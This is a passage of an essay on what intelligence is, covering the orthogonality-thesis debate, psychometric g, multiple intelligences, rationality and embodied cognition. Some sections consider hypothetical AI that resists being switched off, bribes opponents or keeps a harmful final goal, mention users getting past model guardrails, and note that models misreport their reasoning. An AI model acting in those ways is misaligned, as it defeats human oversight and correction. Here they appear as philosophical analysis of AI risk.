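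Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. It depends on general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence. They accept both premises when "intelligence" has a different sense in each, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. It still doesn't follow even though general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the orthogonality thesis would cover only one part of the machine's intelligence, and another part might lead it to change its goals.

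They try to repair the argument by using the general sense of intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then implies that a machine that surpasses us in every intellectual ability could have any goal. They find this implausible because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life.

This shows that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, which the thesis allows. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection leads machines with very different goals towards similar, decent ones. Human experience is only weak evidence for that. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist can both reflect and learn for decades and still stay loyal to their own countries. Where people's values do converge, the cause may be a shared biology and social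 life that a machine might lack.

Müller and Cannon also try using the instrumental sense in both premises. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it is no threat because it considers only moves on the board. A dangerous version would have to notice that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They call this stepping outside the frame of the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a Go machine that can widen its frame that far would not also realize that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go.

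But the general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. She has changed an instrumental goal to serve a final one. Similarly, a Go machine that thinks about its power supply is considering more facts and actions, but it can still judge them all by whether they help it win. Protecting its power supply helps it win at Go, while giving up the goal of winning usually doesn't, so it has a reason to keep that goal.

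Müller and Cannon consider two extra premises that might save the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection can't reveal a better one. They object that human extinction would then be a "risk" only from some people's point of view. The second is that a machine might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They doubt this is possible, partly because philosophers such as Kant held that knowing one's duty gives one some motivation to do it. But they grant that, with this premise, the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, though badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

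Müller later discussed the paper with readers online. He said that he and Cannon had looked for the best argument in the literature and had not claimed that the risk was zero. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, and Müller agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. He also said that, as he and Cannon interpret Bostrom's thesis, a machine cannot consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. But the thesis allows a machine to consider the question, answer it correctly and carry on making paperclips. When another reader argued that people only revise intermediate goals, Müller conceded that the paper had no theory of how goals relate to one another.

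### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the instrumental sense is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which an intelligent machine might keep a bad goal, and rejected them all because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström goes through the four:

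1. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rules this out, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can.
2. It might be able to reflect but never do so. He expects constant reflection on instrumental goals and some on final goals, though how much may depend on its design.
3. It might reflect but never revise its final goal. He thinks this is nearly right, with rare exceptions.
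4. It might revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts towards.

In the third case, a machine that makes paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal would produce a trillion paperclips and switching would produce a thousand (these numbers are invented), it keeps its goal. In one of the exceptions, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

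The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that clever couldn't realize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer has the same weakness as the utility function of Shah's twitching robot. If every apparent change of goal is evidence of a deeper goal, nothing a machine does can be evidence against Häggström's view. His mechanism describes how an agent with a fixed final goal would behave, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will have one. He leaves open whether people have one.

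Häggström also claims that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. He answers the question about the Go machine by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and a superintelligence could consider anything that people can. In the strong sense, the machine can also conclude that the thought is true. More intelligence makes false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible in the strong sense. The thought that killing everyone has negative utility is also false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily than the machine because they are confused about what they want. The closest human comparison he gives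 for the machine's commitment to its goal is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

Even if all intelligence is instrumental, meaning that it serves whatever goals a person has, it could still affect which goals that person ends up with. Eyesight also serves whatever goals a person has, but what people see sometimes changes what they want.

### If there are moral facts

Häggström admits that his defence could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three conditions hold, a paperclip maximizer might see that killing people is wrong and stop. He also admits that his reply to Lindenfors would then be somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal like paperclip maximization is possible.

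Each condition is controversial. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 56% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 35% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Häggström doubts that all three hold, but would give them some probability. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at roughly 10%. If the conditions had a 30% chance of holding, and they made AI safe, a 10% estimate that ignored them would fall to 7%.

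True moral beliefs might not make a machine safe. If the moral truth were that we should maximize pleasure, a machine that acted on it might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure. Bostrom has suggested a compromise of turning almost all of the accessible universe into such matter and leaving the Milky Way for people.

Häggström credits a middle position to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. Reflection might lead minds from many starting goals to a few stable ones, instead of leaving nearly every goal in place or leading every mind to the same one. The orthogonality thesis would then be false in its broad form, but dangerous machines would still be possible. Developers would have to find out which starting goals lead to good results.

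### Practical wisdom and new values

Those who think that intelligence includes choosing good goals need to explain how it does so. One way to test their explanation is to ask whether the quality it describes would be just as useful to someone with bad aims. If so, that quality may well be part of intelligence, but it does not ensure good goals.

Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is skill at reaching any aim, which is admirable if the aim is noble and villainous if it is not. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. This makes wisdom a better quality than cleverness, but it does not make a clever villain less intelligent. Aristotle also wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends rather than the ends themselves, so a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

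In the 1970s, the philosopher David Wiggins argued that deliberation includes working out what an end consists in. Someone who wants to be a good parent has to decide what that means for a particular child before looking for ways to do it. This takes knowledge and imagination, and people can do it well or badly, so it is a kind of intelligence that a calculation with a fixed utility function leaves out. But a gangster who wants respect also has to work out what respect would consist in, so this kind of intelligence can serve bad goals as well as good ones.

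In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard examines how people acquire new values. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class in the hope of coming to love classical music. The student cannot be acting out of love for the music, because she doesn't love it yet, and if she only wanted a good grade she wouldn't care whether she ever did. Callard argues that the student acts on a reason she knows is incomplete and expects to understand better later.

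Expected utility theory has trouble with this case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 evenings of concerts are worth −1 unit each to the student now but would be worth 2 each if she came to love the music. She loses 40 units by her present values and gains 80 by her future ones, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. If she judged the new value only by her present enjoyment, as Häggström's machine judges ecosystems by paperclips, she would stay at home. A rationalist can reply that she already wants a richer life and that the class is a means to it. Even so, she has to discover what is good about the music, and she could not have included that in her utility function beforehand.

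Some of what she learns, such as hearing a theme return in a different key, is clearly intellectual. Caring about the music is less clearly a form of intelligence, since a trained listener could hear everything in a symphony and still be bored.

### Wise machines

*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and other psychologists and computer scientists, treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve. In such a problem, the values at stake may have no common scale, the outcomes may be impossible to list, or the choice may change what the person wants, as with Callard's class.

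People have many rules of thumb for these problems, but the rules conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Johnson and colleagues argue that wise people manage their rules through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. They look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the result makes sense. In one example, a leading cardiologist realizes that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case before accepting his opinion. This account addresses how people choose the right rule, a question that the research on simple rules left open.

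The cardiologist's skills are part of intelligence by any reasonable definition, and a fraudster could use all of them. Johnson and colleagues grant that wisdom involves more than metacognition, since most theories of wisdom also include concern for others. They suggest that this concern may often benefit even selfish people, who have to deal with the same partners again and protect their reputations. A machine powerful enough not to need partners would not have that incentive.

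To make AI safer, Johnson and colleagues propose giving it the right strategies instead of the "right" values. One strategy might be to avoid any action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. But this rule contains a value judgement, because it treats harm from acting as worse than harm from standing by. The proposal would also be hard to test. Developers usually train AI on its answers, so a system could learn to give a wise person's answers without reasoning like one. They therefore want to evaluate the reasoning as well, though they warn that models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached an answer.

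### Many values instead of one

The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the stronger claim that intelligence cannot work in the real world without a rich set of values. He starts with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, inner mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution kept adding different kinds of selectors without combining them into a single utility function.

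Heylighen argues that these values also solve the frame problem by directing attention to what matters. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player who considered every possibility would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. In the real world, the number of possibilities has no such limit. He argues that large language models can handle this problem because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. A model asked to maximize paperclip production would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

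Chess programs are a good counterexample to the first part of this argument. Stockfish has one goal and beats every human player without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, because it can estimate which positions are promising. An agent therefore needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but it doesn't need many final goals, or humane ones, to do so. Heylighen also says that language models need guardrails against requests for things like bomb-making instructions, and that users may get around them. When a user succeeds, the model applies its knowledge without the values that were supposed to come with it. His paperclip example is evidence about what current models are likely to suggest, but Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible.

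Heylighen is more convincing about the advantages of competing values. If an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, its fear can become stronger than its hunger in time for it to escape. A single utility function could represent this too, by giving safety more weight when a predator is near, but its designer would have to anticipate such situations. Several partly independent values can restrain one another when the designer has left something out, which is a protection that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips lacks.

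This is a good practical reason to give AI more than one value, and having several values may also be part of what makes animals and people intelligent. But it doesn't make their goals good. A pirate captain who balances greed, fear, pride and loyalty to his crew may adapt better than one who cares only about gold, and rob more ships as a result.

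## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general ability that people have in different amounts, which would support the rationalist habit of ranking minds on one scale. Critics reply that the tests leave out important kinds of intelligence, or that the pattern has no single cause.

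### What Spearman found

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a comparison of 33 boys at a preparatory school. He had their exam results and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For pitch and musical talent, he relied on the 22 boys who took music lessons. These are some of the correlations, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they have no tendency to match:

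| | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | 0.40 |

All ten correlations are positive. Even people who were better at telling two musical notes apart tended to be better at Latin and Greek. The sample was tiny, but psychologists have since found positive correlations among mental tests in many populations.

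Spearman proposed that all the tests draw on one common factor, later called g. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Five loadings, 0.95 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.66 for pitch and 0.65 for music, reproduce all ten correlations to within 0.05. For English and music, for example, 0.80 × 0.65 is 0.52, and the table has 0.51. Larger sets of tests usually need more than one factor, so most psychologists now put broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between g and the individual tests.

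The g factor summarizes how people differ. If everyone had an equally good memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, even if every test depended on it. So g cannot identify what separates people from mice, which is what Yudkowsky means by intelligence. It also doesn't show what causes the correlations it summarizes. Psychologists have proposed causes including mental speed, working memory and brain size, but as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues noted in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), none of these has won general acceptance as the single cause.

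### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson developed an older alternative, in which each test uses many small, unrelated mental processes. Two tests correlate because they happen to share some of these processes. Critics such as Arthur Jensen objected that some tests with little in common correlate strongly, while remembering digits forwards correlates only modestly with remembering them backwards.

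Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which mental skills help one another to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They adapted equations that biologists use for species living in the same ecosystem:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other skill j

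Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each skill therefore ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Suppose there are only two skills, memory and vocabulary, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.5. A child with a limit of 2 for both skills ends up with 4 in each. A second child, with a limit of 4 for memory and 2 for vocabulary, ends up with about 6.7 in memory and 5.3 in vocabulary. The second child has a better vocabulary only because of the better memory.

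The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. They drew each person's limit for each skill independently, so a person with a high limit for one skill was no more likely to have a high limit for another. When the skills did not affect one another, the correlations between them were close to zero. When each skill helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. Two simulated people could have the same overall score for different reasons, one because of high limits for memory and the other because of high limits for language.

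The researchers also simulated the usual explanation by removing the help between skills and making each person's limits correlate, and the results looked almost the same. Test scores from a single occasion therefore can't always distinguish a general ability from skills that help one another. When skills helped others in the same group more than those outside it, the model also produced layers like those psychologists find in real tests, with four group factors beneath a general one.

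Tests of the same people over time are more informative. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and reasoning twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with a higher score on either test gained more on the other. Mutualism predicts this, but the study was observational, so something else, such as better schooling, might explain part of it.

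If mutualism is right, some people are still better than others at most mental tasks, but the reason is that a person's skills develop together. A mind that acquired its skills separately might not show the same pattern. Researchers have begun to use factor analysis to study whether AI models show it.

### Multiple intelligences

Other psychologists object to the choice of tests. *Contemporary Theories of Intelligence* (Kaufman, Kaufman and Plucker, 2012) describes the theories of multiple intelligences and successful intelligence as partly a response to what traditional tests miss.

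Howard Gardner introduced the theory of multiple intelligences in 1983. He now lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (control of the body), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognizing and classifying things in nature). He thinks modern schools value and test only the first two. His evidence includes people with brain damage who lose one ability and keep another, and prodigies who excel in a single field.

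*Beyond g*, which Visser published with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006, tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences on 200 people. Each participant took two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general mental ability. Most of the scores correlated, which would not happen if the intelligences were independent, and the analysis produced a large general factor. The two tests most closely tied to that factor were a mathematical one and a classification task from the naturalistic domain, which Gardner had added as a separate intelligence.

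All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical and bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not. With 200 people, a correlation must be above about 0.14 to be significant, so these tests had little or nothing to do with general ability in this sample. Spearman found a different result for music, perhaps because he used a ranking of the boys' musical talent rather than a short test. A defender of g could reply that dancing well is a talent and not a form of intelligence, but excluding the abilities that don't fit makes g general partly by definition.

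Gardner objected that the tests relied too much on language and logic, although Visser had included nonverbal measures for most of the eight intelligences. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers have not agreed on a set of tests for Gardner's intelligences. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) defended the theory against the psychologist Lynn Waterhouse, who had argued that schools should not use it. Waterhouse replied in *Inadequate Evidence for Multiple Intelligences, Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence Theories* that they had offered no evidence to validate it.

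The correlations are good evidence against eight independent intelligences, but they don't refute the weaker claim that the brain handles language, space and music by partly separate mechanisms. In the mutualism simulation, 16 entirely separate skills produced a strong general factor, so Gardner could be right that the mechanisms are separate even if he is wrong that the scores are independent.

### Practical and emotional intelligence

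Robert Sternberg's theory of successful intelligence adds creative and practical intelligence to the analytical kind that he thinks ordinary tests measure. He and his colleagues measure practical intelligence by testing tacit knowledge, which people need to succeed at something but rarely learn from formal teaching. For example, a manager might rate several ways of dealing with a difficult subordinate and score well if the ratings are close to those of experienced managers.

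In 1990 Richard Wagner and Sternberg reported a study of 45 managers on a leadership course. Tacit knowledge correlated at 0.61 with the managers' performance in a simulated business, compared with 0.38 for IQ. Because the group was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.77 for tacit knowledge and from 0.10 to 0.61 for IQ.

Sternberg's group claimed that practical intelligence is a general ability, distinct from g, that predicts success at least as well. Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, reviewed the evidence in 2003 and argued that the claim rested on a few poorly documented studies in five occupations, and that the group had reported its results selectively. Sternberg answered by pointing to his wider research. Gottfredson's criticism is strongest against the claim that practical intelligence is general. A good manager's tacit knowledge might simply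 be experience of management, and it would have to help in unrelated fields to rival g.

Differences in scores on ordinary intelligence tests account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well people do their jobs, according to a 2022 estimate by Paul Sackett and colleagues. They re-examined the usual statistical corrections and put the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31, below the figure of about 0.5 that psychologists had long cited. Much of the remaining variation may come from experience, effort, health and luck rather than other kinds of intelligence.

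Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognize, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed it as a form of intelligence in 1990, and the journalist Daniel Goleman made it famous in a 1995 bestseller. Some psychologists measure it with problems that have better and worse answers, such as identifying the emotion in a photograph of a face. Others use questionnaires in which people describe themselves, often including their motivation and confidence.

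In 2020, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues combined studies of more than 42,000 students and found that scores on problem-based tests of emotional intelligence correlated at 0.24 with academic performance. Once the researchers accounted for intelligence and personality, the tests explained only a further 1.7% of the variation in performance. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found in 2010 that such tests explained just a further 0.2% of the variation in job performance overall, though they were more useful for jobs that involve a lot of emotional work. Some questionnaires seemed to predict job performance much better, but Joseph and other colleagues found in 2015 that this advantage disappeared when they accounted for overlapping traits, such as conscientiousness and belief in one's own abilities.

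Emotional intelligence may fit within the general pattern. In a 2014 study, MacCann and three colleagues gave 688 students a range of tests, and emotional intelligence looked like another broad ability beneath g, alongside verbal and spatial ability. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's broad use of "intelligence", which includes social skill. But even if understanding people and solving equations are correlated, someone can be much better at one than the other.

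### Intelligence without rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich also thinks that intelligence tests miss something important, which in his view is rationality. Like rationalists, he means both epistemic and instrumental rationality. In 1993 he coined the term "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

One of his examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% believed in astrology. Sternberg warned that psychologists could use the label against anyone whose beliefs they didn't share. Stanovich replied that the test is how people weigh the evidence, not which conclusion they reach. In particular, he blames a lack of necessary tools, such as probability theory, that some people have never learned, and bad ideas that others have picked up, such as conspiracy theories and get-rich-quick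 schemes.

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich argued that rational thinking is surprisingly independent of intelligence, so dysrationalia should be fairly common. He later built a long test of rationality with Richard West and Maggie Toplak. *The Rationality Quotient* (2016) describes the test, which includes probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence, financial knowledge and belief in conspiracies. Among more than 700 people, the total score correlated at about 0.7 with intelligence.

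That is a strong correlation. If both scores follow a normal curve, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 2.5% chance of being below average in rationality. With a correlation of 0.3, which is closer to what earlier studies found for many single biases, the chance would be about 26%. Part of the difference between the correlations arises because one or two questions measure a bias poorly, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

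Stanovich can still reply that two abilities can correlate strongly without being the same, and that people can learn to reason about probability without raising their IQ. Intelligent people can also use their ability to find better arguments for a mistake, and Stanovich found that intelligence offers almost no protection against myside bias, an important error in which people judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe.

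His work therefore makes it harder to cite psychologists' neglect of some abilities as a criticism of the rationalists. On his account, the rationalist idea of intelligence includes something valuable that IQ tests leave out. But for the same reason, the rationalists can't simply treat g as a measure of what they mean by intelligence.

### A history of ranking people

The philosopher Stephen Cave is suspicious of ranking people by intelligence at all. In *Intelligence: A History*, a 2017 essay in *Aeon*, he argues that Western thinkers have long used intelligence to decide who should rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and Aristotle held that men's superior reason entitled them to rule over women and slaves. European colonizers later justified their power over other peoples in the same way. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted the supposedly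 gifted to have more children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized tens of thousands of people. Officials had classed many of them as "feeble-minded", often using intelligence tests.

Cave suggests that this history also helps explain the fear of superintelligent machines. People who believe that the more intelligent have a right to rule others have reason to worry about meeting something more intelligent than themselves.

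The usual reply is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, who was also a eugenicist, developed the mathematics of correlation, but the correlations among Spearman's schoolboys don't depend on anyone's politics. Evidence can also correct the false conclusions of earlier psychologists. In 1923 Carl Brigham used the US Army's intelligence tests, which included questions about American brands and sports, to argue that recent immigrants were innately less intelligent than other Americans. He withdrew his conclusions in 1930, after deciding that such tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups.

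The reply is correct about g, but Cave's history still gives people a reason to check whether a test is fair to those who score badly on it. It also draws attention to the assumption that whoever scores higher should be in charge, which no correlation can support. A forecast that intelligent machines would take control doesn't assume that they would deserve it, but it does need an argument that intelligence leads to power.

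### The comparison with strength

Scott Alexander, who defended Bayesianism against Chapman, thinks critics often demand more of "intelligence" than of other general words. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares it with physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means only that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and nearly any other test, not that he has more of some pure essence of strength. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people would have little use for the word "strength".

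By this standard, intelligence does well. Alexander reports that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of people's stronger and weaker hands correlate only slightly more, at 0.76. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. This is lower than one might expect of the world's best chess player, but it puts him in the top 1% of people on a test that has nothing to do with chess.

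The comparison with strength shows that "more intelligent" can be meaningful even if intelligence is not a single thing. It also fits mutualism, since a general word is useful when the abilities it covers reliably correlate, whatever the cause. But the correlation has to hold among the things being compared. Arm and leg strength correlate partly because the same body supplies both with blood and hormones, and training often improves both. Alexander gives similar reasons for intelligence, such as health, education and the efficiency of the brain, and he argues that differences between species largely follow the number of neurons. Most of these causes do not apply to machines, so the correlations among people's abilities are weak evidence about how a machine's abilities will correlate.

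Alexander accepts that we sometimes can't say which of two people is stronger or more intelligent. Tyson might win at boxing while Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, and Einstein was better at physics while Beethoven was better at composing. A machine that beat people at nearly everything would be more intelligent than they are in the same ordinary sense that Tyson is stronger than the grandmother. If it were far ahead at some things and far behind at others, comparing it with people would be more like comparing Einstein with Beethoven.

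## Does intelligence depend on a body and an environment?

In most mental tests, people sit still and answer questions. Some philosophers and roboticists think such tests don't measure the most basic part of intelligence, which is acting skilfully with a body in a real place. On their view, people form explicit beliefs and compare options mainly when their skill is not enough.

### Skill without rules

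The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of perception and the body. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages of learning to drive. A novice follows rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver notices more than anyone can consider, so adopts a plan that determines what to ignore. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is approaching a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down by the right amount without having to decide.

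Dreyfus thinks practice teaches an expert's brain to distinguish thousands of kinds of situation and respond to each, rather than to follow the novice's rules faster or unconsciously. Strong chess players can choose a good move in 5 to 10 seconds, which he thinks leaves little time to compare alternatives. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers, at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. That was only one player, and in 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters blunder more in rapid games than in slow ones, so calculation probably helps when there is time for it.

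Dreyfus also denies that experts need a goal in mind. A good tennis player feels the swing going wrong and corrects it, without picturing the ideal swing. Merleau-Ponty compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes round because each bit of film responds to the forces on it, although nothing in the bubble represents a sphere. Dreyfus therefore rejects expected utility as an account of how skill works, but he accepts that a swing can succeed or fail. Optimization power still applies to the tennis player, because it measures only results.

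The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi counted skills such as cycling as tacit knowledge, an idea he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a curve. For a given lean, doubling the speed calls for a curve a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi therefore concluded that people can't put all their knowledge into statements, yet Bayesians usually assign probabilities to statements.

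A Bayesian can reply that the nervous system may handle probabilities without expressing them as statements. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target while a display shifted the apparent position of their finger sideways, by 1 centimetre on average. Partway through the reach, people got a glimpse of the shifted position, which was sometimes blurred. If the glimpse suggests a shift of 2 centimetres and is as uncertain as the shifts are variable, the best estimate is halfway between the glimpse and the average, at 1.5 centimetres. People relied more on the average when the glimpse was more blurred, roughly in line with Bayes' theorem, without consciously calculating. Tacit skill can therefore be close to Bayesian, at least in simple reaching.

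### Robots without a map

In the 1980s most mobile robots built a model of the room, planned a route and then moved, often very slowly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, and no central program stored beliefs or compared plans. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at it again whenever it needs to.

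This worked well for walking over rough ground and avoiding collisions, but a robot with no memory can't go back for something it saw an hour ago. Dreyfus admired the approach, but in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) he objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn what mattered. Early Roomba vacuum cleaners from iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, bounced around rooms without a map. In 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that builds one, which lets it clean in rows and resume where it stopped after recharging. Central models are therefore useful even for vacuuming, though Brooks had shown that a robot can do a lot without them.

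### Thinking as something bodies do

The enactive view, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), goes further. In Sheffield's summary in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, minds are something bodies do, unlike software, which can be moved to another device. Johannes Jaeger, who argues that computers cannot fully work out what is relevant, also supports the enactive view.

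Decision theory takes the possible states of the world and the agent's values as given, and enactivists reject this starting point. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium has to feed itself to stay alive. On this view, an organism's needs and movements determine what its world contains, so there is no neutral list of states for it to assign probabilities to.

*The Embodied Mind* cites an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movement carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth, while the passive ones didn't put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and walked over apparent drops. The passive kittens caught up after about two days of moving freely.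 The experiment shows that movement helps kittens learn to use their eyes, but not that thinking consists of bodily activity or that a different kind of system couldn't learn about depth in some other way.

### The ant's way home

After finding food, desert ants walk more or less straight home. They do this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of the distances and directions they have walked. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, so the direct way home is √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. Ants take directions from the sky and distances from their own steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and those with shortened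 legs went less than 6 metres.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the ant to contrast two views. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is one universal capacity on which different systems can be compared, while intelligence pluralism holds that it is many context-dependent capacities with no common measure. The ant's path integration suits a bare desert but would do very badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere.

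Realists answer that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a good route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists reply that "route planning" is a label human observers impose. In their view, the ant just does what happened to work for its ancestors, so its problem is different from a person's. In making this reply, Oldenburg and colleagues describe ants as following chemical gradients, which is a different method from path integration. The ants on stilts went to the wrong place even though the nest smelled and looked the same. They must have been relying on an internal record of distance, and it is hard to explain that record's purpose without mentioning the way home.

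Another experiment gives the realist qualified support. In 2015 Antoine Wystrach, Michael Mangan and Barbara Webb tested ants whose running totals pointed in a different direction from familiar views. The ants took a direction between the two, and gave the running total more weight after longer journeys, when its direction is more reliable. The weights matched those an ideal statistician would use. But a further test suggested that the ants were using the length of the journey as a substitute for estimating reliability. They were probably following a rule of thumb that produced the behaviour the Bayesian ideal predicted.

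Realists such as Legg and Hutter can also accept that the best method depends on the environment. Their measure, universal intelligence, averages performance over environments, so an agent that used path integration in deserts and landmarks in forests would score higher than one that used either method everywhere. Pluralists have a better objection to the averaging itself, because no fact about the ant determines how much weight deserts should get compared with forests.

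Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a difficulty. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest comparing more specific properties, such as a system's efficiency, innovativeness and danger to other agents, but only within a particular group of agents. Someone who worries about advanced AI could accept this, because they mainly want to know what AI could do in the world people live in and don't need to rank it against other species.

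### Goals in cells and tissues

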